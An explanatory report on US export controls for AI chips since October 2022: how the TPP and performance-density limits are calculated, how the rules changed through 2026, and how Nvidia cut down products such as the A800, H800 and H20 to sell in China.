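# AI chips designed to fall just below US export limits, and the instability of those limits

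## What US chip export controls restrict and why they matter for AI

US export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of the current series of regulations on 7 October 2022. The regulations define restricted chips by numerical measures of performance, so a chip that scores just below the limits avoids the strictest requirements. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, and its rival AMD have both designed products for China to stay below the limits. BIS has moved the limits in response, and since 2025 the government has also relaxed, waived and extended them. The controls matter beyond trade policy because many proposals for governing AI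 also depend on controlling who can obtain large amounts of computing power.

### What the chips do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual point of reference. Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of a very large collection of numbers called weights. To turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, the computer repeatedly multiplies the input by these weights and adds up the results. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so an accelerator can do thousands of them at once.

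Training sets the weights. The chips compute the network's prediction for a stretch of text, compare it with the real text, and calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the error slightly. A developer of a large model repeats this over trillions of words. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the chips compute only the prediction, once for each fragment of text the model produces. A single training run takes far more computing than a single inference, but users make so many requests that inference takes the larger share overall. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of that share from about 2021, 80% to 90% from Nvidia and 90% from Amazon's cloud business. A shortage of chips therefore limits both which models a developer can train and how many customers it can serve.

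Developers need thousands of chips to train the largest AI models. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required US companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached when Sastry and colleagues wrote. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so one chip would need 10^11 seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, for a run of that size. Twenty thousand chips would need 58 days at full speed, and longer in practice because no developer keeps every chip fully busy. Large models also need many chips for their memory. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so running even one copy takes about 25 chips.

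Chips working on the same job also have to exchange intermediate results. In a typical training run, groups of chips process different batches of data, then pool their corrections to the weights before any of them can start the next step. If the links between them are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, therefore matters as well as arithmetic speed, and regulators have at times limited it too.

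### The case for controlling compute

"Compute" means computing power, whether measured in chips, operations per second or total operations. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling who can obtain or use large amounts of it. Sastry and 18 co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities and institutes still provide the fullest case for this approach.

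Sastry and colleagues begin by noting that the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more and buying more chips. They had reason to do so because researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training data and compute increase. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these laws don't reliably predict how well a model will do any particular task, but the laws made large purchases of compute look like a fairly safe investment.

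Compute is also easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip is a physical object, so its holder can keep others from using it, and two users cannot both use the same second of its computing time. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. But a satellite photograph of such a building does not reveal which model its owner is training there, and a determined government could build underground.

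Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, memory and links to other chips, which they cannot do with, for example, researchers' talent. They can therefore set numerical export limits, and chip designers can see exactly where those limits lie.

The chip industry is also highly concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90% of the market for making advanced chips to other companies' designs. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. A government with influence over a handful of companies can therefore affect nearly the whole supply. Concentration is probably the least durable of compute's advantages, since it depends on who can build factories rather than on the nature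 of chips themselves. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which surveys twenty technical mechanisms for monitoring and restricting chips, argues that the period in which concentration makes such mechanisms practical is already narrowing.

Ansari also points to a gap between the general case and the export controls in force. The controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot shipments that reach China through third countries, and stop forbidden customers from renting chips abroad or pooling weaker ones. A licence requirement alone does not provide these abilities.

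### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of item a code and a technical description. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entries 3A090, for high-performance chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. 3A090 now defines these chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's arithmetic speed. The rules target data-centre chips and leave most consumer products, such as gaming hardware, alone.

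An item on the list can still be exported, but the exporter needs a licence for certain destinations, which in October 2022 meant China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the new entries to add about 1,600 licence applications a year. Officials decide each application under the review policy attached to the item. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to grant the licence. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits. In 2022 BIS chose a presumption of denial for nearly everything, with an exception for chipmaking items bound for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain partner countries.

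How BIS reviews licence applications can matter as much as which chips need a licence. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January 2026, BIS moved chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, on several conditions. The H200 still needed a licence, but refusal was no longer the default. BIS expected this to encourage companies to apply and forecast a hundred more applications a year.

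BIS can make such changes quickly. Most US agencies have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from that procedure. BIS often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. The October 2022 rule came into force in stages between 7 and 21 October, while the deadline for comments was 12 December. In some of the 43 responses, commenters asked for more consultation and longer notice. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That is a reasonable argument for tightening limits quickly, but the exemption also covers loosening them. The January 2026 relaxation took effect on the day it was published,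 with no earlier proposal.

US export controls can also cover chips made abroad. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and a restricted chip may never pass through the United States on its way to a customer. Such chips are covered through a foreign direct product rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls within US jurisdiction if its maker produced it directly with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is the product of such technology. An AI chip must also meet the performance parameters of the control list, and, in the rule's earlier form, the seller must have known that it was going to China or Macau. A Taiwanese factory that uses American design software or machinery can therefore need US government permission to ship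 a Taiwanese-made chip to Shanghai. BIS later widened the test to destinations worldwide, and it kept that scope in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even when a chip falls within US jurisdiction, whether a given sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use.

### Two aims that are easy to confuse

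Discussions of chip controls often conflate the aim of keeping a rival state behind with the aim of limiting how fast anyone, in any country, builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the US controls to slow China's AI development, not frontier AI in general. It justified the 2022 rule by China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and by China's use of AI to monitor its citizens. A year later, it cited the premise of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that American security requires American leadership in science and technology. The strongest evidence is the January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay US customers' orders or divert factory capacity from them. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI in general would have no reason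 to protect its own developers' chip supply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers more directly to frontier AI. It is meant to hinder the training of advanced "super intelligence" models. US rules of late 2026 use that phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", not to mean AI beyond human ability. But the restriction concerns companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, chiefly China. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the government to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

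Sastry and colleagues describe export controls as a way to slow geopolitical adversaries, and list "changing the overall pace of AI progress" as a separate possible aim of compute policy. Ansari reviews proposals for this second aim, including a global "pause button" with caps on operations enforced in the chips themselves, and a conditional treaty under which states would verify one another's compliance. Actual law has gone less far, and neither the European Union's AI Act nor Executive Order 14110 set a ceiling on training. The Act places duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the order required reports until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

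Keeping a rival behind and slowing frontier AI require different measures of success. A government can keep its lead over a rival even while both countries speed up, but to slow frontier AI it would have to limit the total computing power available for AI. If officials block a shipment to Beijing and the chips go to a data centre in Texas instead, they help keep China behind but do little or nothing to slow frontier AI. The US record is still relevant to both aims, because either kind of limit needs a workable definition of a powerful chip, a way to track the chips, and officials who keep the limit in place when that becomes difficult. It is less direct evidence about slowing frontier AI, which would require a government to restrain its own companies as well as a competitor's.

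### Main turns, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS announces a licence requirement for sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS redraws the limits and extends them to more countries.
- 2 December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
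- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers.
- April 2025: The government requires a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for that market.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
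- August 2025: Nvidia and AMD agree to give the government a share of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China if the government receives 25%.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

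## How the limits measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which reflects its peak arithmetic speed. The agency later added limits on speed per square millimetre of silicon and on how fast a chip moves data. Most of the numbers come from the manufacturer's specifications.

### Total processing performance

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security defined TPP by a formula, applied to every processing unit on the chip and then added up:

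TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"MacTOPS" is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Neural network computation consists largely of this step. The formula multiplies by 2 because chip makers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. So 2 × MacTOPS is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, and TPP is that number times the bit length.

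A chip's TPP can be calculated from its arithmetic units, such as the Tensor Cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017 for AI. Each of the first Tensor Cores could multiply two four-by-four grids of 16-bit numbers and add a third grid in one clock cycle, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues. That takes 64 multiply-accumulates, four for each of the sixteen results. An imaginary chip with 500 of these cores, running at 1.5 billion cycles per second, would perform 48 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Its TPP would be 2 × 48 × 16 = 1,536.

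The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so a raw count would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying by the bit length removes this difference. For example, BIS says a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently in different number formats, the highest score counts. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular account of Nvidia's progress, for mixing 16-bit with 4-bit operations, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they find it to be.

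An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The 16-bit calculation, 989 × 16 = 15,824, gives the same result apart from rounding.

A chip's TPP is easy to overstate by a factor of two, because data sheets often give speeds that assume "sparsity". Many of the numbers in a neural network can be zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2020 can skip some of this work if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, which doubles their theoretical speed. BIS counts only the "dense" speed, without this shortcut. Using the H100's sparse 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second would give a TPP of 31,664, twice the correct figure.

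The opposite mistake is to halve a figure that is already dense. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* describes the H100's 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second as a sparse figure, halves it and gets a TPP of 7,912. The figures are easy to confuse because 1,979 trillion is both the H100's dense speed at 8 bits and its sparse speed at 16 bits. The mistake didn't affect the article's conclusion, because 7,912 is well above the 4,800 limit, but it would make a chip with a true TPP of 9,000 seem legal.

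The formula replaced a less careful one that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in October 2022. The earlier version multiplied bit length by trillions of operations per second, and it counted operations from multiplications down to the manipulation of single bits. It used the longest input or output as the bit length. Tensor Cores can multiply 16-bit numbers while keeping the running total in 32 bits, so on a literal reading some chips' scores would double. Commenters also pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. BIS considered writing a practical guide, but decided to simplify the formula instead and kept the limit at 4,800.

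### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone lets buyers get the same total from more, weaker chips. BIS added performance density (PD) in October 2023 to prevent this. PD is a chip's TPP divided by its "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a piece of silicon carrying circuits, and one chip may contain several. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in more advanced manufacturing processes. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's PD by adding memory stacks or cheap, older planar dies.

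Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip, performs 242 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,936. Eight of them have a combined TPP of 15,488, nearly as much as one H100, yet each is far below the 4,800 limit. Tom's Hardware gives the L4's die area as 294 square millimetres, so its PD is about 6.6. BIS put chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a PD of at least 5.92, including the L4, in the same category as the most powerful ones. The H100, with a die of 814 square millimetres, has a PD of about 19.

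The density limits matter most for chips of middling performance. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 must have a PD below 1.6 to avoid all of the 2023 limits, which would take about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, nearly four times the area of the H100's die. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 only needs a PD below 3.2, for which 750 square millimetres is enough. The practical ceiling for a data-centre chip on a single die about the size of the H100's is therefore a TPP slightly below 2,400, half the 4,800 limit.

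Performance density (PD) doesn't matter for chips with a TPP below 1,600. Ten chips at 1,599 each would stay under the limits however small their dies were, and their combined TPP would be higher than an H100's. The PD limits don't prevent a buyer from replacing big chips with small ones, but they make it more awkward and probably more expensive, since the buyer has to connect, house and power more chips.

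### Memory and interconnect bandwidth

A chip can do its arithmetic only as fast as data reaches it. That depends on interconnect bandwidth and on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read and write its own memory. BIS has limited both, though not always at the same time.

In October 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it reached 4,800 on the arithmetic measure and had an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS added up all of the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, except connections to its working memory, so a single link carrying 300 gigabytes per second each way met the bandwidth condition. A chip with slower links was exempt no matter how much arithmetic it could do. BIS dropped the interconnect condition from the main limit a year later. It told one commenter in a published reply that the condition remains, but the revised entry for advanced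 chips, 3A090, does not contain it. A version set at 150 gigabytes per second remains only in 3A991, a much less restrictive entry.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added a control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. The control covers HBM with a memory bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack or its package, but exempts HBM already packaged with a processor. It therefore made it harder for Chinese companies to buy memory for their own processors, while a finished Nvidia chip with the same memory attached still had to meet only the TPP and PD limits.

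In April 2025, the US government extended the licence requirement to Nvidia's H20 and to other chips that match its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Tom's Hardware had listed the H20 at 4 terabytes per second for memory and 900 gigabytes per second for its links to other chips. The government set this limit in a letter to Nvidia instead of a published regulation, so it did not appear on the Commerce Control List.

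The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses bandwidth differently, to decide which licence applications officials will consider on their merits. It defines "total DRAM bandwidth" as the speed at which data moves between the processor and all of its working memory, whether HBM or the cheaper memory in graphics cards. Interconnect bandwidth covers all of a chip's inputs and outputs except links to other chips in the same package. Applicants must include in the memory total any memory traffic they do not count as interconnect bandwidth, so they cannot leave it out of both.

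### The limits since October 2022

| Date | Limit on an individual chip | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 (in force 21 October) | Bit length × trillions of operations per second of 4,800 or more, together with interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more | Licence required |
| 17 October 2023 (in force 17 November), upper tier, 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with PD of 5.92 or more | Licence required for data-centre chips |
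| 17 October 2023 (in force 17 November), lower tier, 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with PD from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with PD from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Licence required unless BIS clears the sale after advance notice |
| 2 December 2024 (compliance from 31 December), 3A090.c | HBM with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre; HBM already packaged with a processor is exempt | Licence required |
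| April 2025, by letter | Memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them matching the H20's | Licence required |
| 15 January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Licence still required, but with case-by-case review if the exporter meets further conditions |

The 2023 tiers differ in how much control the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has over a sale. For a data-centre chip in the lower tier, the exporter can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter tells BIS about the planned sale and waits up to 25 calendar days for BIS to either clear the shipment or require a licence application. In April 2024, BIS specified that the notice must include the chip's TPP and PD, along with a data sheet or similar document showing the chip's purpose and how the company markets it. Both tiers were still in use in 2026,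 and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated 31 May 2026, uses the same labels for them.

The numbers in the January 2026 row only mark which chips are eligible for case-by-case review, and are not a new export limit. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP of 15,832, which is still well above the 2023 limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the relaxation could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The chips eligible for review still need a licence, so the smaller figure is better understood as the gap that would remain if officials approved the sales.

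### Chips not marketed for data centres

Gaming cards use much the same processors as data-centre products, but the 2022 limit mostly did not cover them because they lacked fast links to other chips. Once BIS removed the interconnect condition, it needed another way to avoid restricting more and more gaming hardware as performance improved, so it made the rules depend on a chip's intended use. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its PD. At 4,800 or above, the exporter can use the same notification procedure as for lower-tier data-centre chips.

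Nvidia's RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, has the same TPP as the L4, 1,936, but Nvidia could sell it in China without restriction, while the L4 needed a licence. The more powerful RTX 4090 performs 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 5,280. The rule left the notification route open for this card, so Tom's Hardware overstated the restriction when it reported that Nvidia could no longer ship the card to China at all.

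A company can't escape the data-centre limits just by relabelling a product. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, said officials would also look at a product's technical characteristics. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that an RTX 4070 Ti with a cooler suited to a server rack would count as a data-centre product. Officials still have to judge whether a product belongs in that category, whereas they can calculate its TPP and PD.

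Buyers can also use gaming cards in data centres. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites reports of Chinese companies using the RTX 3090 and 4090 for AI. Nvidia offers its fastest communication between chips only in its data-centre products, which makes clusters of gaming cards less efficient. But it restricts direct transfers between RTX 4090s only through driver software, and in June 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp released modified drivers that enabled them. A distinction based on a product's intended use is therefore weaker if the product's owner can change what it does by installing new software.

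### What the measurements leave out

TPP measures arithmetic speed, the property of AI chips that has improved fastest. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed in Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed increases roughly 127-fold in a decade, but memory size and bandwidth increase only about eightfold. As arithmetic speed outpaces memory, chips have to wait for data more often, so a limit on arithmetic speed alone becomes a poorer guide to how useful a chip is.

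None of the limits restricts how much memory a chip has. The H20 has 96 gigabytes, compared with the H100's usual 80, so the trillion-weight model that needs 25 H100s would fit on 21 H20s. Using fewer chips reduces the traffic between them, and Gupta and colleagues argue that extra memory can be more useful to a developer than faster cores. BIS seems to have recognised the omission. Since January 2026, it has required companies that want case-by-case review to report a chip's memory capacity and peak power consumption, but it sets no maximum for either.

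Better software can get more work out of the same TPP. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, performs 156 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 4,992 either way. A developer who uses 8-bit numbers where 32-bit ones were once necessary can therefore do up to four times as many operations on the same chip. The loss of accuracy can be small. Gupta and colleagues cite a test in which converting a Meta language model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers changed its prediction score by about 0.02%. They conclude that software can overcome limits on hardware. This is true for reaching a fixed level of capability, but it is less convincing as an argument about the gap between countries, because American developers can use the same techniques on better chips.

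TPP is also a theoretical maximum, and real programs never reach it. If one chip spends 40% of its time on useful arithmetic and another with the same TPP spends 20%, the first does twice as much work. The difference depends on memory, links between chips, software and the job itself. The original definition didn't require a measurement, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assumed that a chip's speed was the highest value its maker claimed in a manual or brochure. For exports under the January 2026 policy, BIS requires an independent, US-headquartered laboratory to test a sample from each shipment. This guards against a chip that is faster than its maker claims, but the laboratory only checks specifications and doesn't measure how well the chip trains a model.

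The limits also don't take price into account. A chip with a third of the H100's TPP at a quarter of the price would give a buyer a third more arithmetic for the same money, before counting the additional networking and electricity. A company with a large budget cares about the total computing power it can afford, and a limit on each chip affects that total only indirectly.

The most important omission is that the limits in the table do not cap how many permitted chips a customer can buy. BIS has begun to count quantities in other ways. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must show that the total TPP of a product sold to China and Macau will not exceed half of the total it has shipped to customers in the United States, so the cap rises with American sales. In November 2026 BIS also set a threshold for data centres serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives this threshold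 as 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

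## How chip makers cut a product down to fit

The quickest way to get under an export limit is to permanently disable part of an existing chip. Nvidia was well prepared to do this in 2022 because it already disabled parts of nearly every large chip it sold, for reasons unrelated to export law.

### Spare circuits and fuses

A chip factory prints many copies of a design, called dies, on each disc of silicon and inevitably leaves some flaws. A larger die is more likely to contain one. Suppose a factory leaves an average of one flaw in every ten square centimetres. A die the size of the H100's, 8.14 square centimetres, would have 0.81 flaws on average. If flaws fall at random, the share of dies with none is e^-0.81, or about 44%. Discarding all the others would more than double the cost of each good die.

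Designers allow for manufacturing defects by including more copies of the repeated parts than the product needs. Nvidia's processors consist mostly of near-identical blocks called streaming multiprocessors, each with its own arithmetic units. The design behind the H100 and H200 has 144 of them, but FPSBench's *GPU Comparison* lists 132 for a version of the H200. Nvidia can therefore sell a die with a few bad blocks as the same product as a die with none.

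The manufacturer turns off unwanted blocks with fuses, which are microscopic conductors on the chip. After testing a die, it breaks selected fuses with a burst of current. Each time the chip starts, control circuits check the fuses and leave off the blocks whose fuses are broken. Nobody can practically mend a broken fuse, so the change is permanent. The same technique lets a company sell one design at several levels of performance. Nvidia's AD102 die, for example, has 18,432 shading units, which are small arithmetic circuits. Nvidia uses the die in several gaming and professional cards. One of them, the L20, has only 11,776 active units, according to TechPowerUp.

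Fuses can disable working parts of a chip as well as defective ones. Gregory Allen (2025), an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to the House Science Committee, that Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links to other chips without reducing their arithmetic speed. Nvidia then sold them in China as the A800. According to Allen, this surprised US officials, who had assumed that Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They had expected Nvidia to need the usual several years to develop a new chip that exceeded only one of the two limits.

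Allen's account of what officials expected comes from unnamed government sources, but such an estimate would have been badly wrong, because Nvidia announced the A800 in early November 2022, a month after BIS issued the rule. The company said at the time that the chip met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Resistance to reprogramming is an advantage of fuses over restrictions in driver software, like those on the RTX 4090.

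### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia could keep a chip's full arithmetic speed if it cut interconnect bandwidth below 600 gigabytes per second.

The A100's fast links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second in total, and Pocketmags reports that Nvidia cut them to 400 for the A800. The connection to the host computer adds 64, so the A800's total is 464, about 23% below the limit. For the H800, Nvidia cut the H100's links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The newer host connection adds 128, so the H800's total is 528, or 12% below the limit. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,832.

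On paper, Nvidia could have cut the A100's arithmetic performance instead of its interconnect bandwidth. The chip's TPP is 4,992, so a 4% cut would have been enough. But on a literal reading of the first formula, the A100 would have scored twice as high, which may be one reason Nvidia cut interconnect bandwidth. The H100 would have needed a cut in arithmetic performance of about 70%.

The H800 also lost most of its capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI training hardly uses them. The chip limit did not require this cut. According to Nvidia, the H200, which has the same processor as the H100, performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, for a score of 67 × 64 = 4,288, below the limit of 4,800. A more likely reason is a separate restriction on chips for Chinese supercomputers, which counts 64-bit and 32-bit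 arithmetic.

### The H20, L20 and L2

BIS dropped the interconnect condition in October 2023, which brought the A800 and H800 under the licence requirement. A week later, the semiconductor analysts Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Wafer Wars* that Nvidia couldn't make another chip for China, even with a completely new design, because the density limit would force it back to something like the V100. On 9 November, eight days before the new limits were due to take effect, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three chips that complied.

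The prediction was close on arithmetic speed. The V100, a 2017 chip, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,000, and the best of the new chips has a TPP of 2,368. But the prediction did not account for the rule no longer limiting interconnect bandwidth and never having limited memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could combine roughly the arithmetic speed of a 2017 chip with memory and links from 2023.

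The highest TPP a data-centre chip can have without entering either tier of the 2023 rule depends on its die area. Below 500 square millimetres, the ceiling is 1,600, since any higher TPP would also put the chip over the density limit of 3.2. From 500 to 750 square millimetres, the ceiling is 3.2 times the area. From 750 to 1,500, it is 2,400. Nvidia had a die in each of these ranges, so a different limit applied to each of its three chips.

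The H20 uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. The 16-bit figure gives the same result (148 × 16). Its performance density (PD) is 2,368 / 814 = 2.91, below the 3.2 limit.

The L20's die measures 609 square millimetres, so its TPP must be at most 1,948 to keep its performance density (PD) below 3.2. The chip performs 239 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,912 and a PD of 3.14.

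FPSBench gives the L2's die area as 294 square millimetres. The chip performs 193 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,544, under the 1,600 threshold. If its TPP had reached 1,600, its PD of 5.25 would have put it in the lower tier.

These results closely match the densities of 2.9, 3.13 and 5.2 listed in 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*.

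Fuses were particularly useful for meeting the density limit, because switching off a circuit lowers a chip's TPP without changing its die area. Patel and colleagues had pointed out that Nvidia couldn't lower the density by padding a chip with blank silicon, because the regulation accounts for that. But the published densities divide TPP by the area of the whole die, including circuits that Nvidia had turned off.

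Nvidia seems to have made the reductions in different ways. The L20 has 368 Tensor Cores, while the L40, a full-strength card with the same die, has 568 according to its Nvidia data sheet (2023). That is 35% fewer cores, and 8-bit speed fell by 34%, so switching off blocks accounts for nearly the whole difference. It can't account for the H20's, because the H20's 8-bit speed is 85% lower than the H100's, but its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic fell by only about a third, from 67 to 44 trillion operations per second. Nvidia must also have slowed the Tensor Cores in the blocks it left on. The L2 needed a smaller cut and is about a fifth slower than the L4.

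The H20 kept the H100's fast links and had more memory than the standard H100. It was also sold at a discount even though the silicon was expensive. Tom's Hardware reported a price of $12,000 to $15,000, compared with about $17,000 for Huawei's competing Ascend 910B. A server with eight H20s cost about $200,000, down from $280,000 for one with eight H800s. Finishing the product also took more than blowing fuses. The H20 slipped to as late as March 2024 because server manufacturers had trouble with it, according to 3DTested.

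Nvidia could not have avoided the controls by combining several small chips on one board. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that the controls cover a circuit board with several separately packaged chips if their combined scores exceed the limits. The same applies to chips built from several smaller dies.

### Gaming and workstation cards

The limit is looser for gaming cards, which only have to stay below a TPP of 4,800. The RTX 4090 exceeded that, so Nvidia designed the RTX 4090D, which it could export to China without any notification.

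The RTX 4090 has 512 Tensor Cores, and FPSBench lists 456 for the RTX 4090D. Both cards have the same maximum clock speed, so 8-bit performance should fall in proportion to the core count, from 660 to about 588 trillion operations per second. The resulting TPP is about 4,700, or 2% below the limit. Dividing that by the die area of 609 square millimetres gives a PD of 7.7. A data-centre chip with the same TPP and PD would be in the most restricted tier.

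For the next generation, Nvidia reduced AI performance more selectively. The RTX 5090D has as many cores as the RTX 5090, so it should run games about as well. But Nvidia advertises 2,375 trillion AI operations per second for the 5090D, compared with 3,352 trillion for the 5090. Those figures are for 4-bit numbers and assume sparsity, which doubles them, so the 5090D's TPP is 2,375 / 2 × 4 = 4,750, and the 5090's is 6,704.

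Memory became the tighter constraint in April 2025, when the government sent Nvidia an unpublished letter. Press reports later put the letter's limit on memory bandwidth at 1,400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with products including the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation and server card that uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and has a reported bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also revised the RTX 5090D, cutting its memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes and its bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes per second.

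A Chinese columnist cited by Asia Times wrote that many developers were using this revised card, the RTX 5090D V2, to train and run AI models because they couldn't get Nvidia's data-centre chips. China itself stopped the trade by blocking imports of the card from 15 May 2026. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* lists practical obstacles to using gaming cards for large AI jobs, including the cards' shape, their drivers and licence terms that forbid using many of them in data centres. It describes these obstacles as manageable with substantial engineering effort.

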